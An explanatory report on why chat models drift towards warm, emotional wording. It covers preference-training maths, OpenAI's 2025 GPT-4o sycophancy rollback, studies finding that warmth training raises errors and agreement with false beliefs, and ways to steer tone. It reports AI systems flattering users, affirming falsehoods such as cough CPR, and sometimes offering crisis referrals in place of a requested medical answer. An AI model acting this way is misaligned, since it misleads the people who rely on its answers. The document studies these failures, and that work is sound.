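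Reward models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", their accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores would discourage chat models from expressing doubt, which may contribute to their overstated summaries of scientific research.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Preference training can turn a narrow majority into a strong habit because it rewards the model for winning votes, not for matching how people's preferences are divided. In the standard version, the developer looks for a model π that maximises

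average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before preference training. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has moved away from it. The number β sets the penalty for moving. The optimal model is

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

so the chance of giving answer y to question x is proportional to its original chance multiplied by an exponential function of its reward r. Dividing by a small β makes small differences in reward matter more.

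Suppose people choose a warm answer over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. A reward model that reproduces this preference will score the warm answer higher by

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a warm answer by e^(0.20/0.1), or about 7.4. If the original model wrote warm answers 20% of the time, training raises the odds from 0.25 to about 1.85 and their share to about 65%.

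The factor of 7.4 is simply the odds of 55 to 45 raised to the tenth power. If β were 1 and the original model wrote equal numbers of warm and plain answers, the trained model would write warm ones 55% of the time, in line with the votes. The table gives the share of warm answers for a model that starts at 20%:

| Votes for the warm answer | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
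| 52% | 23% | 36% | 55% |
| 55% | 27% | 65% | 93% |
| 60% | 36% | 94% | more than 99% |

This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate for any real chat model. It assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, which differ only in warmth, that the reward gap is the same for every question, and that training reaches the exact optimum. Real training usually stops earlier, and the effect of a given β depends on how the developer scales the rewards. By the same calculation, if a reward model slightly favours cold wording, as most in *EVALUESTEER* did, training will make warm answers rarer.

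The 52.6% win rate that remained after controls in the Arena example would raise the share of warm answers from 20% to about 42% at β = 0.1. But reward models don't automatically separate tone from quality the way that regression tries to. If better answers in the training data also tend to be warmer, a reward model may use warmth as a proxy for quality and reward it more than voters would.

This process works against people who prefer plain answers. The 55% could mean that everybody slightly prefers warmth, or that 55% of people always want it and 45% never do. The reward model receives the same totals in both cases, and the trained model gives warm answers about 65% of the time to both groups.

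### The GPT-4o rollback

A 2025 update to GPT-4o showed how this can go wrong in a real product. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

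OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Adding a second signal can reverse the result. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.2 points below a plain one on the main signal and 0.3 points above it on users' thumbs ratings. With the main signal alone and β = 0.1, the share of flattering answers falls from 20% to about 3%. If the developer weights both signals equally, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 points and its share rises from 20% to about 29%.

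In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a comforting answer judges it on the spot, before finding out whether the advice turns out badly or the same comfort feels hollow by the tenth time.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no test specifically for sycophancy. It released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

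This is good evidence that optimising for immediate approval can affect tone, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The update also changed memory and added newer data, and OpenAI says only that each "may have played a part". It hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs signal.

### Other possible causes

Pretraining alone is a poor explanation for why chat models write too emotionally in general. It could supply some of the emotion, since the base models that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested wrote slightly more joyful news than journalists did, but their news was less emotional overall. The web also contains plenty of dry text, so something has to make a chat model use one register rather than another.

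Written demonstrations are a stronger candidate. People or existing models write the ideal responses that OpenAI uses for instruction tuning. If those responses open with sympathy or praise, the new model will learn to do the same, whether or not anyone would vote for it. Responses written by older models could also pass their tone on to newer ones. Demonstrations can also make responses less emotional, as Ghate and colleagues suspect they did in *EVALUESTEER*.

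The share of warm answers after preference training also depends on the share the model gave after pretraining and demonstrations. In the example above, a model that started with 1% warm answers instead of 20% would end up with only 7%, with the same votes and β. Demonstrations could therefore introduce a habit that preference training then makes more common.

System prompts can change tone within hours. During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI reduced much of the harm with a new prompt on Sunday night, before the full rollback. But suppressing a habit with a prompt doesn't show that a prompt caused it. A prompt remains the most plausible cause of the teaser endings of March 2026, but not of the plain offers of further help, which also appeared without a system prompt.

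Companies sometimes make a warmer tone the default as a deliberate design decision, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1. Votes may still explain why a company thinks users will like that tone.

The easiest way to separate the causes is to measure tone in the same model after each stage of training. *RSI Arena* has a suitable set of models. Ten AI agents each trained a model from the same base model using example answers, and six then added preference training. In the first round, people rated these six models an average of 1,024 and the other four 940, after controls for length and formatting. The agents also used different data and methods, so preference training may not account for the whole difference. The paper does not measure tone, but scoring the ten models' answers for warmth would show whether the six with the higher average rating were also more emotional.

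## Benefits and costs of a warm tone

Raters tend to reward warmth, sometimes with good reason. The case for warmth is strongest in medicine, where a frightened patient may not trust, or even finish reading, a correct answer written like a textbook.

*Can "AI" be a Doctor?* (Barone, Di Serio and colleagues, 2026) compared physicians' answers with models' answers and with physicians' answers that models had rewritten. Some questions came from US National Institutes of Health (NIH) websites, where experts explain diseases to the public. The others came from iCliniq, an online service where patients describe their own problems and licensed physicians reply. The main comparison used about 50 questions from each source.

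The models worked under three prompts. Under the "base" prompt, they had to write in a formal, scientific tone in the third person, so the answers don't show their default style. Under the "empathy" prompt, they had to use short sentences, common words and little jargon. Despite its name, this prompt didn't mention feelings. Under the rewriting prompt, they received the physician's answer and had to write an easier version in a "professional, supportive tone", with nothing added.

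To measure readability, the researchers used the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 12.3, the end of high school. Cutting those figures to 12 and 1.5 lowers the grade to 6.8. One classifier sorted the answers into five classes from very negative to very positive, and another checked them for 28 emotions. Patients who didn't know who had written each answer rated how supportive and reassuring its tone felt on a scale from 1 to 5.

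These are some of the results for the NIH questions:

| Answers | Reading grade | Labelled "very negative" | Patients' rating of tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH experts | 11.5 | 37% | 2.3 |
| Mixtral, formal | 12.9 | 43% | 3.7 |
| Mixtral, simple language | 11.9 | 24% | 4.8 |
| Mixtral, rewriting | 11.2 | 22% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5, formal | 16.9 | 40% | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, simple language | 10.0 | 22% | 3.8 |
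| GPT-5, rewriting | 10.3 | 22% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, formal | 14.3 | 82% | 3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple language | 11.3 | 48% | 3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, rewriting | 13.2 | 56% | 4.5 |

### Was Claude really "very negative"?

The "very negative" label can't be a good guide to tone. The classifier gave it to 82% of Claude's formal answers and only 37% of the experts' texts, but the patients found Claude's answers more supportive. The emotion classifier labelled about 86% of the same Claude answers "approval".

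Claude often gave cautious, evasive answers when a question lacked clinical detail, and Barone and colleagues think the classifier mistook this uncertainty for negativity. That fits the iCliniq results, where patients supplied more detail and only 6% of Claude's answers were labelled very negative. But the share for human experts also fell, from 37% for the NIH texts to 6% for the iCliniq physicians' answers, and no one suggests that the NIH's experts were evasive. Hedging also explains little of the 56% for Claude's rewrites, since Claude was given the expert's full answer.

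The subject matter is probably part of the cause. A classifier trained on general text may react to terms such as "kidney failure" even when the tone is neutral, just as the word lists count "risks" as fear. Researchers could test this by replacing the disease in each answer with something harmless and keeping the rest of the wording the same.

"Caring" is a more plausible label for warmth, though it also comes from a general-purpose classifier. Caring was the main emotion in 8% of the experts' NIH texts and 76.5% of Mixtral's rewrites of them. On iCliniq, it was the main emotion in 33% of the physicians' replies and 92% of GPT-5's, an amplification ratio of 2.8, even though GPT-5 was instructed to sound formal and scientific.

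### How much warmth helps

Rewriting raised the tone rating of the NIH texts from 2.3 to between 4.2 and 4.9, depending on the model. Those texts had a lot of room for improvement because they are web pages written for a general audience. The iCliniq physicians were each answering a particular person, and their replies already scored 4.65. GPT-5's rewrites raised that score only to 4.96.

Some of the gain may come from clarity. The "empathy" prompt asked only for simple language, yet it raised every model's tone rating in the table by at least 0.7 points over the formal prompt. People may feel better looked after when they understand what they read. If so, a model could give patients much of the benefit without telling them how they feel, which is what annoyed users about ChatGPT's comforting phrases.

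Medical experts were less impressed. On iCliniq, they gave the physicians' replies 5 out of 5 for accuracy, while the rewrites by all four models they rated averaged 3, with a standard deviation of 2.83. Two raters who gave 5 and 1 would produce exactly those figures, and most of the other expert scores also fit a panel of two. One expert may have found serious errors where the other found none. (At least one entry is impossible. No set of scores from 1 to 5 can have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.83, as the table gives for the precision of Med-PaLM's rewrites.)

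Barone and colleagues conclude that rewriting preserves clinical meaning, largely because a program rated the rewrites as very similar in meaning to the originals. They acknowledge that such a program can miss a wrong dose. Two experts who disagree aren't enough to show that the rewrites were inaccurate, but they are a reason for the physician to check each rewrite before it goes out.

Who does the rating also matters. In a study by Ayers and colleagues, evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers to physicians' answers on a Reddit forum 79% of the time. Barone and colleagues, who cite the study, describe the evaluators as Reddit users, but they were health professionals who read the exchanges afterwards. In a cancer study that Barone and colleagues also cite, patients rated chatbots as more empathetic than physicians, and in a third study an automated score favoured ChatGPT. Clinicians can judge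 whether the advice is right but may not notice what a worried layperson finds cold, whereas patients can tell when an answer feels cold but may not notice when the advice is wrong.

The patients in the 2026 comparison read answers to about 30 preset questions, so their ratings can't show how a reply feels to the person waiting for it. No one measured whether warmer answers led people to take a medicine or see a doctor.

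### Five models trained to be warm

Patients can't easily tell whether a warm answer is correct. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested whether training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate.

Researchers started with 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer as if it came from the user's "closest and most supportive friend", with empathy, reassurance, contractions and an inclusive "we". They told it to keep every fact and add little length, and compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then trained five models on the warm answers: Llama 3.1 in two sizes (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

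Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions from four tests:

| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate after warm training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 points |

Warm training raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points across models and tests, with statistical controls for both. That is about one extra wrong answer in every 13 or 14.

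Some of the errors were dangerous. Most models call coughing to stop a heart attack a hoax. When asked whether it works, a warm model replied that it was "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief", according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web page about the study.

Other mistakes had nothing to do with sparing the user's feelings. Asked for a word that means both a musical instrument and a quarter bottle of champagne, a Llama model trained to be warm called the question "a fun one" and answered "flute" instead of "piccolo". So either a friendly style makes a model less accurate in general, or the training reduced accuracy in some other way.

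### Percentages and percentage points

Warm training raised errors by a relative average of 60.3% across the four tests. The relative increases were largest on tests where the original models rarely failed, such as Disinfo.

The paper's abstract gives the rise as 10 to 30 percentage points, well above the average of 7.43 points. The institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), changed this to "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes" and "up to 30% less accurate". These are different claims, and the relative increase in mistakes was larger than 30% on average. The University of Oxford's version of the release, also titled *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, uses percentage points but keeps the range of 10 to 30.

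The range makes more sense next to the results for each model, which appeared in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). The table gives the rise in error rate in percentage points, averaged over the four tests:

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
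| Llama 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Only one model exceeded 10 points on plain questions. Qwen came close to 30 points, but only when a sad user also stated a false belief.

### Sadness and false beliefs

To test the effect of emotion, the researchers added sentences such as "I'm feeling down about everything lately" before a question. When these sentences expressed sadness, the average gap between warm and original models grew from 7.43 to 11.9 percentage points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

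However, sadness widened the gap sharply only for Qwen and both Llamas, and narrowed it for Mistral and GPT-4o. GPT-4o was the most accurate of the five, so stronger models may be better at comforting someone while still answering accurately, but one model isn't enough to show that.

When the user stated a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" when asking about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. Ibrahim and colleagues also describe the warm models as about 40% more likely, in relative terms, to affirm a false belief.

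Not all of the 11 points are sycophancy, because the warm models already made more errors when the user stated no belief. The extra sycophancy is the part that appears only when the user is wrong:

extra sycophancy = (E_warm, belief − E_warm, no belief) − (E_original, belief − E_original, no belief)

where E is the error rate. Pooling all the emotional and social contexts, the 2025 version gives a gap of 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so the extra sycophancy is about 3.4 points. Warm training did make models more sycophantic on average, but most of the extra errors would have occurred anyway.

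The same calculation on otherwise plain questions gives 5.0 points for Llama 8B, 3.5 for Qwen, 2.7 for GPT-4o, −0.3 for Llama 70B and −1.7 for Mistral. Adding a false belief therefore increased errors slightly less in the warm Mistral than in the original, perhaps because the warm version already got about a third of the questions wrong and had fewer correct answers to lose.

### What the controls rule out

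The training might simply have damaged the models. Ibrahim and colleagues gave them two standard ability tests, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The warm models did about as well as the originals, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This makes a general loss of knowledge or safeguards unlikely for the four larger models. It doesn't rule out narrower damage, because the four main tests required written answers, which is a different task from choosing an option on a multiple-choice test.

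Adjusting for answer length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points. Length was another possible factor because the warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the originals. GPT-4o graded the answers and had instructions to mark one correct if any part of it matched the right answer, so longer answers had more chances to match.

As the most important control, the researchers trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and the condition, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. So neither the conversations nor training on rewritten answers is enough to cause the losses.

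The warm and cold answers still differ in ways other than warmth. A direct, concise answer gives a definite claim, which may itself help accuracy, and Ibrahim and colleagues accept that the two styles may differ in several ways. The comparison is also less well controlled for GPT-4o, because cold training was unstable and needed a lower learning rate, so each training step changed the model less.

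The researchers also tested the same three models without training them for warmth, using a system prompt that told them to be warm. Errors often rose, but less than with training and less consistently. In the 2025 version, Ibrahim and colleagues report that Qwen's accuracy on plain questions fell from 82.6% to 78.5%, while Llama 70B's rose from 78.1% to 82.5%. Llama's accuracy fell only when a sad user stated a false belief, by 3.7 points. A warm tone can therefore lower accuracy even in models that weren't trained for warmth, but it doesn't always.

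### Is warmth the cause?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the Oxford experiment lacked a neutral control model trained on the same conversations with their original answers. They ran this control with 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models of about 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

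The neutral training lowered accuracy about as much as the warm training did. Averaged over the three models and the three knowledge tests that both studies used (TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA), accuracy fell by 6.3 points after neutral training and 5.9 after warm training. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to a mismatch between the long casual chats in the training data and the single factual questions in the tests.

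This is a serious objection for small models. It is less convincing for larger ones, because the cold models in the Oxford experiment also learned from casual chats and mostly kept their accuracy. Shi and colleagues don't discuss that result in their main text. Their neutral answers were also ChatGPT's originals, whereas GPT-4o rewrote both the warm and the cold answers in the Oxford experiment. If the original answers were worse than what the models could already write, training on them would lower accuracy whatever their tone. Shi and colleagues also tested TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, a different format from the one used at Oxford.

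The paper's second experiment provides some evidence against warmth. It used two versions of a smaller training set that matched the tests, one warm throughout and one whose tone depended on the task. Warm training on this set hardly changed factual accuracy. But on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, honesty fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen and 13 for DeepSeek. All three did better with the varied tone. There was no neutral version of this set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warmth, but it suggests that honesty under pressure is more at risk than factual accuracy.

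Shi and colleagues also criticise the automatic score the Oxford team used to track warmth. The score measures how much more likely a text is to follow "My friend said" than "The stranger said". When people judged which of two answers was more empathetic, the score matched their choice only 31% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. However, empathy isn't the same as warmth, and the Oxford team had checked with human raters that its warm models sounded warmer.

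The two papers also differ on emotional users. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to questions, both models they tested scored higher for honesty on MASK, with or without extra training. Their medical reasoning usually got worse. Without the extra training, Llama's accuracy fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent people to crisis support instead of answering their medical question. Comforting users can therefore make a model less accurate, even if it is no less honest, when the comfort replaces the answer.

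### Why warmth and agreement might go together

People often soften the truth to protect a relationship. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn to associate warm language with accommodating behaviour because the two tend to appear together in human writing. Preference training could strengthen this association if raters reward warmth over correctness.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a geometric version of this idea. A model's internal state is a long list of numbers, and a trait can correspond to a direction in the space of possible states. If θ is the angle between the direction for warmth and the direction for complying with unsafe requests, then

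change in compliance = change in warmth × cos θ

If the directions for warmth and compliance have a cosine of 0.5, each unit of added warmth also adds half a unit of compliance. A model could become warmer without becoming more compliant if the cosine were 0.

The paper's training method made four models both warmer and safer, so a model can gain warmth without losing safety. In three of the four, it also produced a lower cosine than ordinary warmth training did. But ordinary warmth training also lowered the cosine relative to the untrained models, so the cosine can't be the whole explanation. The account also concerns unsafe requests, which the warm Oxford models refused as often as before. It would need a separate test on false beliefs.

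### From the experiment to real chatbots

In the Oxford experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately pushed five models from 2024 towards sounding like a best friend, and the 7.43 points are the effect of that change. The experiment doesn't measure how any product's default tone affects accuracy. The original models were already chat models with a tone of their own, and a company that makes its model warmer may train it for accuracy at the same time. Nobody can therefore use this figure to work out how many errors GPT-5.1 made because OpenAI gave it a warmer default.

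Cold training made Llama 70B more accurate but had little effect on the accuracy of Qwen and GPT-4o, so making a chatbot colder does not necessarily improve it.

The researchers think the experiment may overstate the risk if people rarely share something personal when they ask a factual question, but may understate it for companion apps, whose developers often use similar training methods on more intimate conversations.

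Ordinary chatbots can be sycophantic without such training. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study doesn't show that a warm tone was the cause. The review recommends testing any change of persona for accuracy and for agreement with false beliefs in the area where people will use it. These tests would give companies the figure that the Oxford experiment can't provide.

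Errors also do more harm if readers believe them. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that Liao and Sundar found people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Being conversational isn't quite the same as being warm, but the warmth training at Oxford encouraged both. If warmth has the same effect on trust, users will be less likely to check the answers of warmer models, even though those answers need more checking.

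## Attempts to control the tone

If a warm tone can make a model's mistakes more common and more convincing, people need a way to reduce it. The simplest way is to ask for a different tone in the prompt. ChatGPT also has warmth and emoji settings, so users don't have to write the request themselves. Developers can adjust the odds of each word as the model writes, or edit the numbers inside the model. Before anyone uses these methods, a company can choose the tone it wants and train the model to write that way.

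### Asking in the prompt

*Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (Sahler and Jentzsch, 2025) tested how well GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, could express an emotion on request. Half of the 80 questions were factual, such as asking for the capital of France, and half were open-ended.

When the prompt mentioned no emotion, a classifier labelled 55 of the 80 answers neutral, 23 joyful, one angry and one fearful. The researchers therefore describe the model's standard tone as joyful to neutral. The joyful answers included 21 of the 40 responses to open-ended questions, but only 2 of the 40 responses to factual ones. People might also sound cheerful when they answer open-ended questions, but the study has no human answers for comparison.

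The researchers then asked for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise in turn, which gave 480 answers for each version of the prompt. They scored each version by comparing the emotion they had requested with the one the classifier detected. For each emotion,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and the overall score is the average across the six. Suppose the classifier finds joy in 72 of the 80 answers that should be joyful, and also in 28 answers that should express something else. Recall is 72/80 = 0.90, precision is 72/100 = 0.72, and F1 is 0.80.

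| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 0.738 |
| Instruction plus a persona named Paul | 0.739 |
| Six examples by one human author | 0.785 |
| Six examples by a different human author | 0.645 |
| Six examples written by Llama 2 | 0.605 |
| Request to explain how the answer expresses the emotion | 0.533 |
| Further training on 96 examples | 0.743 |

The best examples beat the plain instruction by 0.047, or very roughly 23 of the 480 answers. Sahler and Jentzsch tried more than 20 prompts and chose the best one using the same questions, so part of that lead may be luck. Another author's examples did worse than no examples. The model also copied features of the examples that had nothing to do with emotion, such as emojis and hashtags. A plain instruction looks safer for most purposes.

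The score measures only whether the classifier could recognise the requested emotion, not whether the emotion was too strong or the answer was useful. In one case, the model expressed sadness by claiming not to know the chemical formula for table salt, and this answer could count as a success.

The study also included no prompts for a neutral tone, which is what people annoyed by ChatGPT's reassurance want. There is less evidence on whether asking for one works. Models given "minimal edit" instructions still rewrote student essays heavily, but they had been asked for a rewrite. When the teacher told ChatGPT to stop suggesting next steps, the instruction had no lasting effect.

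### Steering each word

Guided generation doesn't depend on the model following an instruction. The system in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* adds two small models, called guides, that influence a larger model while it writes:

1. The large model proposes several possible next words, each with a probability.
2. One guide reads the headline so far with each candidate added, and estimates how likely it is to be clickbait.
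3. The other guide rates how strongly each version uses the devices the developer has chosen, such as a question or an emotional angle.
4. The system raises or lowers the probabilities, picks a word and starts again.

The adjustment, before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, is

new log-probability = original log-probability + λ₊ × engagement score − λ₋ × clickbait score

The developer sets the two weights, λ₊ and λ₋. In an invented example, the model gives "shocking" a probability of 0.30 and "large" 0.20, which is odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of "shocking". "Shocking" has an engagement score of 0.8 and a clickbait score of 0.9, while "large" has scores of 0.5 and 0.2. With λ₊ = 0.5 and λ₋ = 0, the odds rise to 1.74 to 1. Raising λ₋ to 1 cuts them to 0.87 to 1, so "large" becomes slightly more likely than "shocking". At λ₋ = 3, "large" is almost five times as likely.

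To train the guides, the researchers took Reuters headlines as neutral examples and had GPT-4o-mini turn each one into clickbait using up to three tactics. They also trained the guides on unfinished headlines, because the guides have to evaluate a headline before it is complete.

The clickbait guide separated the Reuters headlines from the GPT-4o-mini versions almost perfectly. This was an easy test, because the guide may partly have been detecting GPT-4o-mini's general style. For the finished system, the paper gives five examples and no human ratings. One example starts from a plain report that Lockheed Martin had won a $450 million Pentagon contract. With λ₊ = 0.5 and no clickbait control, it became "What is Behind the Pentagon's $450 Million Investment in Lockheed Martin?" With λ₋ = 1, it became "Lockheed Martin Lands Lucrative Pentagon Deal: But at What Cost to Taxpayers?" The second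 version was meant to be more restrained, but it drops the amount and hints at a scandal. Another controlled headline begins with "Behind Closed Doors" and ends with "Encryption Secrets", neither of which was in the original.

The training data may explain this. Every example of an engaging device came from a clickbait headline, so the engagement guide was never trained on headlines that were engaging without being clickbait. If both guides gave a word the same score S, the two terms would combine into (λ₊ − λ₋)S. The settings 0.5 and 1 would then act as a single, weaker penalty on clickbait. A better test would train the engagement guide on lively headlines that editors had approved.

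### Editing a direction inside the model

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, change the model itself. They gave a model 10,000 harmless requests, once with no style instruction and once with a system prompt for a style such as pessimism. At each layer, they took the model's activations, the lists of numbers that make up its internal state, subtracted the first set from the second, and averaged the differences. This produced a candidate direction for the style at each layer, and GPT-4 helped select the one that worked best.

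The edit applies to the weight matrices, the tables of learned numbers that produce each layer's output. If r is the style direction, scaled to length 1, and W is one of these matrices, the new matrix is

W′ = W ± α r rᵀ W

An output h then becomes h ± α(r · h)r. This multiplies the part of h that points along r, the style component, by 1 ± α and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Adding with α = 1.2 makes the style component 2.2 times as large, and subtracting with α = 1 removes it. The edit therefore scales whatever style is already present and has no effect on an output that contains none.

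These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with GPT-4 rating quality out of 10 and judging whether each answer had the requested style:

| Method | Quality | Answers in the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Preference training for the style | 7.71 | 82% |
| Edit, α = 1.0 | 5.23 | 45% |
| Edit, best α for each style | 7.13 | 95% |
| Edit, then preference training | 7.95 | 96% |
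| System prompt, mixed styles | 7.55 | 75% |
| Edit, pessimistic and poetic | 7.36 | 95% |

Xu and Sheng write that the edit achieves substantially higher adherence than system prompts, but it did better only on mixed styles. For single styles, the prompt did better on both measures. Only two of the eight styles in the averages, happy and sad, are emotional. The others include French and rap, which are much easier for a judge to recognise than a slightly gloomier tone.

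The edit keeps working in long conversations. In a test with an 8,192-token context window, the system prompt stopped working at about the 36th turn because the program deleted the oldest text first, starting with the prompt. A developer could avoid this by deleting old messages instead, but the prompt would still take up space in the window, unlike the edit.

Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by about 3.4 points in both models tested, while scores on six other tests fell by 1.2 points or less. Changing the style can evidently affect truthfulness here too, although the paper doesn't give separate results for each style.

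The experiment does not test what else changes when a chat model's default cheerfulness is removed, though that edit would be the most relevant to unrequested reassurance. A direction may also change more than the trait it is named for. After a "pessimistic" edit, a model that had plainly described a street scene wrote that a stop sign stood "as if guarding the threshold to another world", which is more mysterious than pessimistic.

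### Asking for one style and getting another

Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, measured such side effects systematically. They identified 12 style words that researchers often use in prompts for chat agents, including "friendly", "empathetic", "engaging" and "concise". GPT-5 mini and two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3, answered opening messages with and without a request for each style. Qwen3 then judged which answer in each pair showed more of each trait. A win rate of 50% for the answers written with the style request means the request made no difference.

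Asking for concise answers lowered the win rate for expertise to 25.6% and for helpfulness to 23.2%. The effects were often asymmetric. Asking for expertise made answers seem more efficient, but asking for efficiency made them seem less expert. Requests for an engaging or outgoing tone usually lengthened the answers, and longer answers tended to win on friendliness and empathy, so length may explain some of the warmth the judge found.

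For five pairs, the researchers tried to restore the lost trait. They either asked for both styles in the prompt or asked for one and added the other's direction to the activations as the model wrote (steering). The table gives win rates against neutral answers, in percent:

| Requested style / lost trait | Style: alone | Style: both in prompt | Style: steering | Trait: alone | Trait: both in prompt | Trait: steering |
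|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise / expert | 81 | 48 | 37 | 28 | 71 | 66 |
| Efficient / helpful | 53 | 39 | 32 | 29 | 95 | 94 |
| Curious / empathetic | 82 | 93 | 94 | 44 | 88 | 82 |
| Engaging / impartial | 98 | 99 | 95 | 30 | 48 | 47 |
| Polite / efficient | 70 | 98 | 96 | 44 | 64 | 46 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that restoring a trait often weakens the requested style. This happened clearly in two of the five pairs, both involving brevity, while in two other pairs the requested style became stronger. An expert answer usually needs detail, so adding expertise to a concise answer makes it longer. The two styles may point in partly opposite directions inside the model, but the study didn't measure this.

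The results for engaging answers are the most relevant to sensational writing. In everyday conversations, asking Qwen3 to be engaging cut its win rate for impartiality to 30%. Asking it to be both engaging and impartial brought impartiality back to about the level of a neutral answer, and the answers stayed just as engaging. A developer who wants lively answers should probably ask for impartiality as well.

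The judge may not have distinguished between the traits. Llama 3's answers won on efficiency 59% of the time when it was asked to be helpful, but only 53% when it was asked to be efficient. The study used no human raters, who might have judged differently. GPT-5 mini showed only weak side effects on practical tasks, so the problem may be smaller in stronger models.

### What developers write down

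OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described the default style in the 2025 version as adaptable and "warm, empathetic, and helpful".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) separates tone from truthfulness. Tone is a weak default that a model may change on a hint, such as a user writing in short, dry sentences. Truthfulness and objectivity should change only when somebody explicitly asks, and "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". OpenAI also says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This intention counts against deliberate teaser endings but doesn't rule out accidental ones. "Non-beneficial" is also open to interpretation, since a teaser might lead to useful advice.

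On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents them as a basis for good judgment when instructions don't cover a situation. The revision dropped most of the detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). It kept the guidance against flattery. The model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

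"Care" in the new Spec includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following social norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This supports comforting a user who says they are distressed, but it offers less guidance on the question about finding love in San Francisco, where the model has to guess whether the user is distressed.

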